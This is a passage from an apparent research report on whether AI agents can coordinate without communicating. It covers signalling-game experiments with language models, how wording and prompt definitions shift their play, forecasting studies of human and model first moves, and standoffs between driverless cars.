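This is a harsher version of the game used to test off-belief learning, in which Alice can signal an animal to Bob with a light. Alice loses 5 points instead of 3 if she removes the wall between them to show him the animal, and Bob gets half a point instead of 1 if he declines to guess. A right guess still gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and Alice gets 1 point if she ends the game.

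Removing the wall secures 10 − 5 = 5 points with any sensible Bob. If Alice uses the light instead, and Bob always guesses and reads her signal correctly with probability q, they earn

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average. This is more than 5 only if q is above 3/4. For two strangers with arbitrary codes, q is only 1/2. Bob should be careful too, because guessing beats declining only if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal.

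The table gives average scores for four text agents over five games per cell.

| | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Grok 4.5** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **Alice: Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Alice: DeepSeek V3.2** | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| **Alice: GPT-5.2** | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Pairs of different models averaged 2.9. Five games are too few to rank the individual pairs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's row implies that it removed the wall in all twenty of its games as Alice, because no other move can lead to exactly 5 points.

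Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, consistently turned the light on for a cat. In the game where it and GPT-5.2 gave the light opposite meanings, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that "a guaranteed 5 is very safe". It still chose to use the light, on the grounds that doing something usually goes with the first option and doing nothing with the second. GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that switching on a light is an active warning and therefore means a dog. It did not consider declining to guess.

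Such failures have at least two possible causes. A model may misjudge how its partner will read a signal, or it may not notice that the players share no convention. Hayler and colleagues think both contribute, but their experiments cannot separate the two causes.

The researchers also gave models the same position 100 times and counted the moves. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three times in four. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed it more than 95% of the time as Alice. As Bob, they usually declined to guess when they saw only the light. From these counts, a forecaster could predict the moves of Qwen3-Max-Thinking quite confidently. The forecaster could also predict that it would do badly when paired with itself, because as Bob it guesses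 "cat" when the light is on, which is right half the time.

Programs did very well with themselves, since each one contains both halves of a code, but not with programs by other models.

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
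| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

The middle column covers only three pairs of programs per model, so the figures for Grok, Claude and DeepSeek could easily have been different. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each seem to have a code they write repeatedly. That consistency did not help them with other models, since programs by different models averaged −0.51, about what they would have earned if each had chosen its code by tossing a coin.

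### How the wording changes play

The names used in a game can change how a language model plays, even when they have no bearing on the payoffs. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point instead, and did so even more when the game was translated into German. Translation could matter in practice because two agents may read the same website in different languages. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) also found that results in the battle of the sexes varied substantially with the language of the prompt and between models.

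Code agents relied heavily on alphabetical order but did not always apply it the same way. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat, although "off" comes before "on" alphabetically. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, so a lit bulb meant a dog. In German, the order of the animals reverses because "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

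The ten-round game led to an even clearer clash. In this game, Alice has to show Bob a square or a circle to tell him whether the correct lever is blue or red.

- Grok 4.1 Fast paired the names in the order in which the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue.
- Gemini 3 Pro sorted the names alphabetically, so a circle meant blue.
- DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice reveal the lever in the first round. After that, a square meant "same as last time" and a circle meant "changed".

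Grok's and Gemini's programs each use a clear rule, but each would interpret every signal from the other backwards. If neither adapted, they would lose 100 points over ten rounds, whereas revealing the lever every round would earn them 50.

Names can also help agents coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal it by playing A or C. The two opposite ways to match actions to cards both earn 10, and a safe action earns 8. Agents that ignore names have to take the safe action. The code agents instead converged on A for 1 and C for 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53.

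In the original version, Tiny Hanabi, programs written by different models averaged 6.48, which is worse than the safe action. These agents did better in the version with two equally good codes, although the payoffs alone would suggest the opposite, because only one code in Tiny Hanabi earns the full 10 points. That code reverses alphabetical order, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. GPT-5.2 worked it out from the payoffs, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose a code it called natural, with A for card 1 and B for card 2, although it expected to average only 9.

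Hayler and colleagues then designed games in which the choice suggested by the labels paid slightly less than another. In one, players could match on a lever that paid 1.01 or on one that paid the usual 1 but was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. In another game, pairing A with 1, B with 2 and so on paid 1, while a scrambled pairing paid 1.01. Claude chose the alphabetical pairing in three of six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher payoff in both games. The others switched between following the labels and following the payoffs, though either approach would have worked if every player had used it.

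Text agents were better than code agents at using meaning as people do. In a game called Hint-Guess, one player helps another identify a card by showing a card from a different hand. If no card in that hand resembles the target, people tend to show an odd one, and the partner infers that the target must be the card with no better match. Text agents did this too and matched the average human success rate of 75%. But they made some mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. In one game, the hinter showed a card identical to the target. The guesser, Grok 4.1 Fast, sorted both hands alphabetically, noted that the hint was second in the hinter's list, and chose the second card in its own list instead of the matching one.

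A convention that people actually follow can cause trouble if only one player relies on it. Many Hanabi players hint only at cards that will be useful later. In a small version of the game, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that covered a playable card and a useless duplicate. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner wouldn't point at a useless card, played the duplicate and lost the game with a score of 0.

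### Playing against a copy

If a model always found the same code natural, it could safely use that code with a copy of itself and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling text agents that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. The models then behaved as if they could rely on a shared code, although they did not have one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, which had nearly always removed the wall, did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of declining.

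Copies did much better in the matching games that Sinishaw and colleagues ran. The comparison is rough because the two studies used mostly different models and different prompts, but the games also require different things. Two copies that always choose "on" match every time, but in Cat and Dog this habit would tell Bob nothing, because Alice must act differently for each animal and Bob must know which action means which. A text agent playing Alice sees only one animal per game, so it may find "on" the natural signal for a cat in one game and for a dog in the next. A code agent has to decide in a single program what to do for each animal and how Bob will interpret it. This probably explains why GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with each other while its text agents could not settle on a code.

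A program can do worse when paired with itself than with other programs. In the permuted lever game, one program written by Claude Opus 4.5 switched to its partner's lever if that lever had a higher number in its own numbering, and otherwise stayed. Because the two players number the levers differently, each can find that the other's lever has the higher number, so both switch at once and fail to match again. Claude's programs matched in an average of 2.27 rounds out of ten when paired with themselves and 6.20 when paired with programs written by other models.

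### Stronger models and more reasoning

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it plays Cat and Dog. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse than Qwen3-14B, although it has about a trillion parameters, roughly seventy times as many. The table shows how often three of the newest models in the study removed the wall when playing Alice, at three settings for reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
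|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models and greatly improved Claude Opus 5's play. But even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini changed in the opposite direction, as Gemini 3 Pro relied on the light and Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall every time. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a new version will play like the last one, or that it will play better.

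Some smaller models scored lower when they reasoned more. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with a copy of itself at the low reasoning setting and 0.86 at the high one. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made such models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast's score also fell, from 1.20 to 0.41, but that difference is within the margin of error. Some reasoning still seems necessary, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B lost most of their good judgement when the researchers switched it off.

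### Coordination-friendly definitions

Developers could try to prevent these failures by giving their agents the same advice. A coordination-friendly definition is a short text of general principles, not specific to any game, that independent developers agree on in advance and add to their agents' prompts. In the version they wrote by hand, Hayler and colleagues tell the agent to avoid any move that depends on an arbitrary convention. To detect such a convention, the agent checks whether a different signalling code would have worked equally well and whether two interchangeable players could have swapped roles. This is close to other-play in plain English, except that the model has to find the symmetries itself.

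With this text in the prompt, all sixteen pairings of the four text agents in the earlier table scored exactly 5 in Cat and Dog. Programs by different models improved from −0.51 to 4.46. In the game with the arrow, agents now consistently chose the lever with a payoff of 1.01, although the text doesn't explain how to weigh names against payoffs. Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent failed less often in six of the nine games, and GPT-5.2 did in five. Programs improved little in most other games.

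Examples were less reliable than principles. When the text agents were instead shown successful play from three other games, pairs of different models averaged 4.8 points in Cat and Dog. But some of those points came from risky signals that the partner happened to read correctly, and some pairs still lost points.

The researchers also had language models search for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a set of candidate texts. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and the brittle bridge, and a critic revised each program to comply with the candidate text being tested. The search kept the texts whose programs worked best with one another. The winning text is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten version. It recommends moves that make sense if the partner reads the situation in any of several plausible ways, and it warns against moves that work only if the partner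 guesses one unstated reason.

This text improved Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent more than the handwritten text did, even though the search had used only programs. It also brought modest gains when programs by different models were paired. For models other than Grok, it did not help when both programs were by the same model. Neither text raised scores in the small version of Hanabi.

The handwritten definition can also make agents too cautious. Suppose Alice picks an arbitrary code in the ten-round game and keeps to it. Bob can only guess in the first round, so they earn 0 on average. He then learns which lever was correct, works out the code and reads it correctly in every later round. Over n rounds they earn an average of 10(n − 1), while revealing the lever every time earns 5n. The code therefore earns the same over two rounds and more over three or more. Over ten rounds, it earns 90 instead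 of 50.

| Ten-round game | Average score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with the definition | 50.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 with the definition | 50.0 | 0% |

The definition rules out the arbitrary first step, so the agents never form the convention that would have raised their scores. Off-belief learning would have the same problem, because it also disregards any convention formed during play. Hayler and colleagues prefer excessive caution to misplaced confidence, which is reasonable when a failure has severe consequences. Here, though, the agents gave up 30 to 45 points on average to avoid a loss that was already fairly rare.

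In two other games, the definition discouraged useful behavior. Grok 4.1 Fast's failures on the brittle bridge rose from 14% to 30%, because each player waited for the other to go first. The average score still improved, from −150 to −16, since a long wait loses far fewer points than a collapse, which loses 1,000. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the alphabetical code was arbitrary, but nearly every program used it. With the definition, the score for programs by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, which is below the score for the safe action. The definition is about whether a convention could have been different, but coordination depends on whether the partner follows it.

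### What repetition changes

Early language models made poor use of repetition. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 types of two-player game for ten rounds each, with the options named F and J. The models did well where self-interest was enough and worse where they had to coordinate. People often take turns in the battle of the sexes, but GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a simple program that took turns. With the restaurant payoffs of 2 and 1, a player who always goes to its own favourite meets a turn-taking partner only every other evening and averages 1 point per evening, while taking turns would give it 1.5.

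GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but had trouble acting on its predictions. It coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. They let the models answer with only one word each round, so models that reason before answering might have done better.

Later models improved with practice at very different rates. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well in the first round of the battle of the sexes and almost perfectly by the last. GPT-4o tended to choose differently from its partner at first but later reached moderate coordination. Llama 3.1 405B also started badly and was still largely uncoordinated at the end. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* reports that letting the players communicate improved coordination in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but worsened it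 in the battle of the sexes.

The proof in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* describes conditions under which repetition does work. An agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its partner's strategy and updates their probabilities after each round. It then draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and plays the best response to it. This suits language models, whose answers are partly random. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most D compared with the best response to its beliefs as a whole, where D is the probability that two separate draws would pick different hypotheses. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example,

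D = 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18.

As evidence accumulates, one hypothesis becomes much more probable than the rest and D shrinks towards 0. This happens only if the true strategy is on the list and the moves actually played distinguish it from the others.

The paper's result about agents that predict only the next move also covers the simpler method of Akata and colleagues, but it holds only if the agents learn to predict one another. If two diners start at different restaurants and each always expects the other to return to the previous evening's restaurant, both will switch every evening and never meet. The proof excludes such agents by requiring their initial beliefs to give some probability to whatever the partner actually does.

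Even when the conditions hold, the proof doesn't identify which equilibrium the players will reach. For example, it allows two agents to hunt hare forever. Liu, Riemer and colleagues report in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* (ICML 2026) that groups of language models left to themselves often settle on equilibria with low total payoffs. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a mediator to decide when to intervene. They rewarded it for the players' welfare and gave it no access to the players' inner workings.

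The mediator learned to intervene where the models had trouble coordinating and to stay out where they didn't. In classic matrix games, one version did better than both never intervening and always intervening. It also matched middling handwritten mediators without adjustments for each game. A trained mediator beat the best handwritten one with the prompts that suited it best, but it performed poorly with other prompts. This is a serious weakness for agents from different developers, which will rarely share a prompt. Those agents would also have to accept the same mediator before they met.

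## Tests of forecasting, for people and for AI systems

Most experiments on coordination report how players behaved but don't test whether their behavior could have been predicted. Researchers test a prediction method by fitting it to some games and scoring its predictions on other games. They have done this for tens of thousands of human first moves. There is much less evidence on AI systems, and most of it comes from experiments with other aims.

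### Scoring a forecast

In the simplest test, the forecaster names the action that most players will choose. Accuracy is the share of games in which the forecaster is right. A random guess among three actions is right a third of the time, so researchers often rescale accuracy into completeness, which is 0 for a random guess and 1 for the best achievable forecast:

completeness = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (best accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

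If perfect accuracy is achievable, a method that is right in 79% of three-action games has a completeness of (0.79 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.69.

A forecaster needs probabilities to work out the chance that two players match. Researchers usually score these forecasts by squared error. If 60% of players choose an action and the forecast was 0.7, the squared error is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. An uninformative forecast of 0.5 would have the same error. A forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.16, so a falsely confident forecast can score much worse than an uninformative one.

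### The most common first move

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) tried to predict the most common choice in games with three actions per player. They began with 86 symmetric games from six laboratory studies. The players got no feedback between games, so every choice was a first move.

A random guess among the equilibrium actions was right in only 42% of these games. The level-1 rule, which predicts that people choose the best response to a partner who plays at random, was right in 72%. Fudenberg and Liang then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the game, and looked at nine games that the tree predicted correctly and the level-1 rule did not. In one, option 3 paid 40, 100 or 0 depending on the partner's choice, while option 1 paid 45, 50 or 21. Option 3 has the higher average, 47 against 39, but 81% of people chose option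 1. People seemed to dislike the risk of getting nothing. The researchers therefore raised every payoff to the power 0.625, which shrinks large payoffs more than small ones. The averages become 9.3 for option 3 and 9.7 for option 1, so the adjusted rule predicts option 1. Its accuracy on the laboratory games was 79%.

The adjusted rule did even better when online workers played 200 new games with random payoffs. But random games tend to be simple, and often contain an action that no sensible player would choose. Fudenberg and Liang therefore trained an algorithm to predict how often people would follow the adjusted rule, and used it to generate 200 games in which people probably wouldn't. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

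| Method | Laboratory games | Random games | Generated games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Any equilibrium action | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Level-1 rule | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Level-1 rule, adjusted for risk | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

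The rule in the fifth row guesses at random if a game has no payoff-dominant equilibrium. It was one of the worst rules on the laboratory games and nearly the best on the generated ones, so a method's score is hard to interpret without a description of the games. Changing the players had less effect. When online workers played the laboratory games, the level-1 rule was right in 68% of them, close to the 72% for the original players.

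A hybrid method, which estimates for each game whether the adjusted rule or the payoff-dominant equilibrium is more likely to be right, was 79% accurate across all the games. It did worst in a group of 60 games that had a good symmetric equilibrium at an action other than the level-1 action, but no outcome that was best for both players. Neither of its two rules was right in more than 42% of these games.

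Predicting the most common choice is also easier than predicting whether two people will coordinate. One of the generated games was a coordination game with three equilibria, one for each option the players could both choose.

| | Partner: 1 | Partner: 2 | Partner: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player: 1** | 90, 90 | 30, 80 | 45, 30 |
| **Player: 2** | 80, 30 | 55, 55 | 37, 5 |
| **Player: 3** | 30, 45 | 5, 37 | 70, 70 |

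Option 2 is the best response to a random partner, but 72% of people chose option 1 and 28% chose option 2. A forecaster who named option 1 would have scored full marks, but two people drawn at random from this group would choose the same option with a probability of about 60% (0.72² + 0.28²).

Individual choices were even harder to predict. Across all the games, a forecaster who already knew the most common choice would have predicted a single person's choice correctly 64.5% of the time. If both players are that predictable and choose independently, the most likely pair of actions occurs about 42% of the time.

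Measured against a perfect forecast, the hybrid's completeness is 69%. But with about 40 answers per game, chance can decide which action is most common. When Fudenberg and Liang used two-thirds of the answers to a game to predict the most common choice in the remaining third, they were right in 83% of games. Measured against that limit, the hybrid's completeness is 92%. Other people's answers to the same game were thus only slightly more useful for prediction than a good rule applied to the payoffs.

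### Noise and larger datasets

In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown identify quantal cognitive hierarchy as the best available model of human play in games that people play once and simultaneously. It combines limited steps of reasoning with noise. A player usually chooses the better action, but makes more mistakes when the actions are close in value. With two actions, the standard formula for such noise is

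P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is the payoff the player expects from each action and a higher η means less noise. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, for example, a level-1 player expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. If η is 1, this player hunts stag with probability 0.38, and if η is 4, with probability 0.12. The strict level-1 rule would predict hare every time.

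Wright and Leyton-Brown emphasise that such a model also needs an accurate description of level-0 players, because higher-level players respond to them. This matters for language models because some tend to choose the first-listed option. A forecaster who assumed that level-0 language models choose at random would miss this tendency and wrongly predict how more sophisticated models respond to it.

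*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) tested models of this kind on far more data. In the study, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 two-by-two games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. They made 93,460 decisions in 1,208 games, each seen from both players' sides. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict from the payoffs alone how many people would choose each action. They treated its score as the best achievable, so the network's completeness is 100% by definition.

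| Method | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 24% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
| The same kind of model, with a network setting its parameters for each game | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 0.0073 | 100% |

The equilibrium forecast had a larger squared error than the random baseline because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. Its completeness of 24% reflects only how closely its predictions tracked people's choices.

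Some of the neural network's error was unavoidable, because each side of a game had only about 39 answers. If people are equally likely to choose either action, chance alone makes the observed share differ from one half, with an average squared error of 0.25/39, or 0.0064.

The increase from 82% to 97% came from letting the players' behaviour vary with the game. People chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, and less consistently when the players' highest payoffs were unequal or when solving the game took more steps of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues turned such features into an index of difficulty. In a second experiment with 1,008 new people and 500 new games, people tended to be less sure of their choices in games with a higher index, though the correlation was weak (0.24). The combined model, fitted only to the first experiment, predicted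 choices in the second with a squared error of 0.0081.

Neither study counts its coordination games or gives a separate score for them, but for Zhu and colleagues the number follows from how they chose the games. They discarded games with no equilibrium in single actions, and included 22 games of each type in which neither player has an action that is always best. Their totals imply 18 such types, or 396 games. Leaving ties aside, each of these games has two equilibria, so about a third of the 1,208 games were coordination games in a broad sense that includes Chicken.

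Fudenberg and Liang report that 52% of the laboratory games, 70% of the random games and 59% of the generated games had a payoff-dominant equilibrium. These figures include games with only one equilibrium, so they don't show how many were coordination games. The generated games tended to have the most equilibria and the random games the fewest. The level-1 rule was less accurate on the sets with more equilibria, although the algorithm had picked the generated games to make the rule fail.

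Both studies used tables that showed only payoffs, so their success in predicting responses to numbers such as 90 and 55 does not extend to predicting focal points, such as strangers' choice of Grand Central Terminal as a meeting place.

### What comparable evidence exists for AI systems

A similar test for language models would collect their choices in many games, fit a forecasting method to some of those choices and score it on the rest. It would also hold back some models and prompt wordings for scoring, because a developer may release a new model or change a prompt. None of the language-model experiments by Aharon, Sinishaw, Cobben or Hayler and their colleagues scored forecasts of two systems' first joint move in this way.

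Some researchers have asked models to predict their partners. GPT-4 could predict a simple turn-taking program in the repeated games of Akata and colleagues, but those predictions relied on earlier rounds. Aharon's team asked models to guess a partner's answer at a first meeting. The coordination index for those guesses measures how often they agreed with one another, so it can be high even when the guesses are wrong.

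The broadest comparison of developers and model generations is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers. Its 38 games include six that it classifies as coordination games:

- two versions of the battle of the sexes;
- a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0;
- a riskier stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, in which hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so with a probability above 3/4, instead of 2/3;
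- a focal-point game;
- matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

The models' coordination rates (the share of rounds in which their choices matched) ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on coordination, but it pools all six games and reports no separate results for the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes or the focal-point game. Pooling makes the rates hard to interpret because two players in equilibrium match only half the time in matching pennies. Two models could also have the same pooled rate while succeeding in different games.

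These rates also do not describe first meetings, because most games lasted ten rounds and the models saw the full history. In the coordination games, the nine frontier models played simple programs that always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated. They never played other models. A high rate for one of these models may therefore show only that it learned to follow a predictable partner. The paper's trial counts are inconsistent, with 54,560 given for one of its two designs but 51,906 for both together.

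### Predicting one model from another

The same paper contains better evidence on first moves in its ten cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma. It reports how often each of nine models cooperated in round 1, before seeing any of the partner's moves. Four Claude models cooperated every time, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.4% of the time. The other four ranged from 12.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 89.7% for GPT-4.1.

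In these data, forecasts are much more accurate when the forecaster knows which model is playing. Suppose the player is equally likely to be any of the nine models. A forecaster who doesn't know which one it is should put the chance of cooperation at 73%, the average rate. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the squared error for a single choice then averages 0.20, only a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If the forecaster knows the model and uses that model's average rate, the error falls to 0.06. But this calculation uses the same data to make and score the forecasts, and coordination games could give different results.

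Knowing how a model's previous version played may help much less. In the next table, each model's cooperation rate over all rounds is the prediction for its successor in the same product line. The last column gives the error from predicting 39.4%, the average of all 25 models, instead.

| Earlier model | Later model | Error using the earlier model | Error using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 70.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 71.5% | 1.1 | 32.1 |
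| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 69.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 70.9% | 1.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 56.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7% | 20.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | 20.2 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% | 28.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.3, 23.0% | GPT-5.4, 48.4% | 25.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% | 32.2 | 33.1 |
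| GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | 13.6 | 37.9 |

For Claude, the earlier version predicted the later one very well. For the seven Google and OpenAI pairs, predictions based on the earlier version missed by 21.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.1 for predictions based on the overall average. The comparison slightly favours the overall average, which includes the later models and so couldn't have been known beforehand. Even so, a forecaster can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one. There was also no steady trend to extrapolate, since Google's Flash models became more cooperative with each generation but its Pro model became less so.

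### Is AI play harder to forecast?

One reason to think so is that new models don't come from a stable population. Zhu and colleagues could predict how new people would play because those people came from the same population as the people in the first experiment. A new model's developer may have changed the training data, the method or the objective, and, as the table shows, the model's behaviour can change a lot as a result.

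Wording also makes play harder to forecast. In the battle of the sexes that Cobben's team ran, two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus matched 68% of the time when the game was presented as a story and 11% when it was presented as a payoff table. A forecaster who knew these rates but thought the two formats equally likely would put the chance of a match at about 40%. The average squared error for a single meeting would be 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Knowing the format would reduce the error to 0.16. People also respond to wording, but the studies of human first moves avoided the problem by showing everyone the same kind of table.

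Forecasts could also go out of date when partners model each other. If two developers each adjust their agent to match the other's, each agent ends up matched to an old version of its partner. Just describing the partner to a model can change how it plays, as happened when Hayler's team told GPT-5.2 that it was playing a copy of itself, so forecasts from tests that leave out this information could be badly wrong.

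On the other hand, there are few widely used models, and a forecaster can study each one. An opening move can depend on how the partner is described but not on anything the partner has done. So if the description stays the same, testing 25 models in both roles takes 50 sets of runs, and the results give forecasts of the opening moves for all 625 ways to fill the two roles. However, companies give the same model different instructions and tools, so there may be far more distinct agents than models.

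A single model also varies less than a group of people. In the repeated runs by Cobben's team, 92% of outcomes matched the most common outcome for the same scenario. With five runs per scenario, some agreement is automatic, since even coin tosses would match their own majority 69% of the time. But 92% is well above that, and above the 64.5% for individual people in Fudenberg and Liang's games. The comparison with people is only suggestive, because those games had three actions per player and the scenarios were different.

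The biggest advantage is that a forecaster can run a model many times before it meets anyone. With a hundred runs, the estimated probability of an action has a standard error of at most five percentage points, and more runs reduce it further. Surveying more people improves the estimate for the population, but any particular stranger's choice remains uncertain. Runs are also cheap. The comparison of 25 models cost $1,950 for 826,990 decisions, or about a quarter of a cent each, while Zhu and colleagues paid people about ten cents per decision before bonuses.

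These runs are useful only if they reproduce the conditions of the real meeting. The forecaster needs the exact model version, its settings and the whole prompt, including the order of the options and the description of the partner. With all of these, an AI system's first move should be easier to forecast than a person's, because the forecaster can sample the same player in the same situation. The AI system's move may well be harder to forecast without the prompt or the model version, because people at least come from a population that changes slowly.

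A forecaster who knows the prompt can also multiply the two players' probabilities, because two copies that answer it separately make independent random choices. If the forecaster doesn't know the wording but both copies receive the same one, multiplying can badly underestimate how often they match, because the wording influences both choices, like the coin toss that A and B both watched before choosing a restaurant.

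A developer is likely to know its own agent well and the partner's agent poorly. Suppose the developer's robot always steps right in the corridor, and the partner's robot steps right with probability q. The robots then pass each other with probability q. The developer's forecast of whether they will pass can be no better than its estimate of q, however many times it tests its own robot.

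## Driving and other deployed systems

Makers of driverless cars are in much the same position as that developer when their cars meet another company's. Traffic law settles most encounters, but in the rest the cars usually have to work out who yields without exchanging messages. The controlled evidence on how they do this comes from a simulation, and the evidence from real roads is mostly videos taken by passengers and bystanders.

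### A simulated ambulance

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which two cars on a two-lane road had to make way for an ambulance coming up behind them. Two versions of the language model GPT-3.5 chose the cars' moves. The researchers had trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and the researchers checked them by hand.

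In each run, a version of GPT-4 that can read images described the simulated road, and each driving model then chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run failed if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the design almost guarantees it, because two cars occupy both lanes if one always pulls over to the right and the other to the left. The result therefore mainly shows that the models usually followed their own rules and did not adjust to each other. The researchers report no runs with two American models or two Indian models. If those pairs had failed often too, the extra training itself would be part of the cause.

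They warn that such a simple experiment may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and steer continuously. Real cars on the same road must also follow the same law, so they are more likely to clash over what the law leaves open, such as which car should reverse on a narrow street.

In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked a street in Austin, Texas, and forced an ambulance on its way to a shooting to change its route, according to *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. One stationary car was enough to cause this, so a blocked ambulance is not in itself evidence that two cars failed to coordinate.

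### Cars from the same maker

Waymo has confirmed one case in which its own cars got in each other's way. In December 2025, a widely shared video showed two empty Waymos touching bumpers on a dead-end street in San Francisco and a third unable to get past. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) quotes Waymo as saying that the cars made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn. Staff had to drive them back to the depot. *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo* (Landymore) describes a second clip in which a man climbs into one car and reverses it. The other then drives off by itself but soon stops again.

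The first video begins after the contact, and accounts of what led to it differ. Zhou writes that one car was apparently pulling out of a driveway, while Landymore describes a car trying to turn round because the street was a dead end. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that driverless cars follow rigid rules and can be too cautious, which makes them hesitate when several meet. That is plausible, but caution explains a standoff better than a collision.

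Other standoffs end quickly. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video of two Waymos stopped at a junction until one turns right. Identical cars can break a tie like this by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each waiting car starts moving with probability 0.2 each second, independently of the other.

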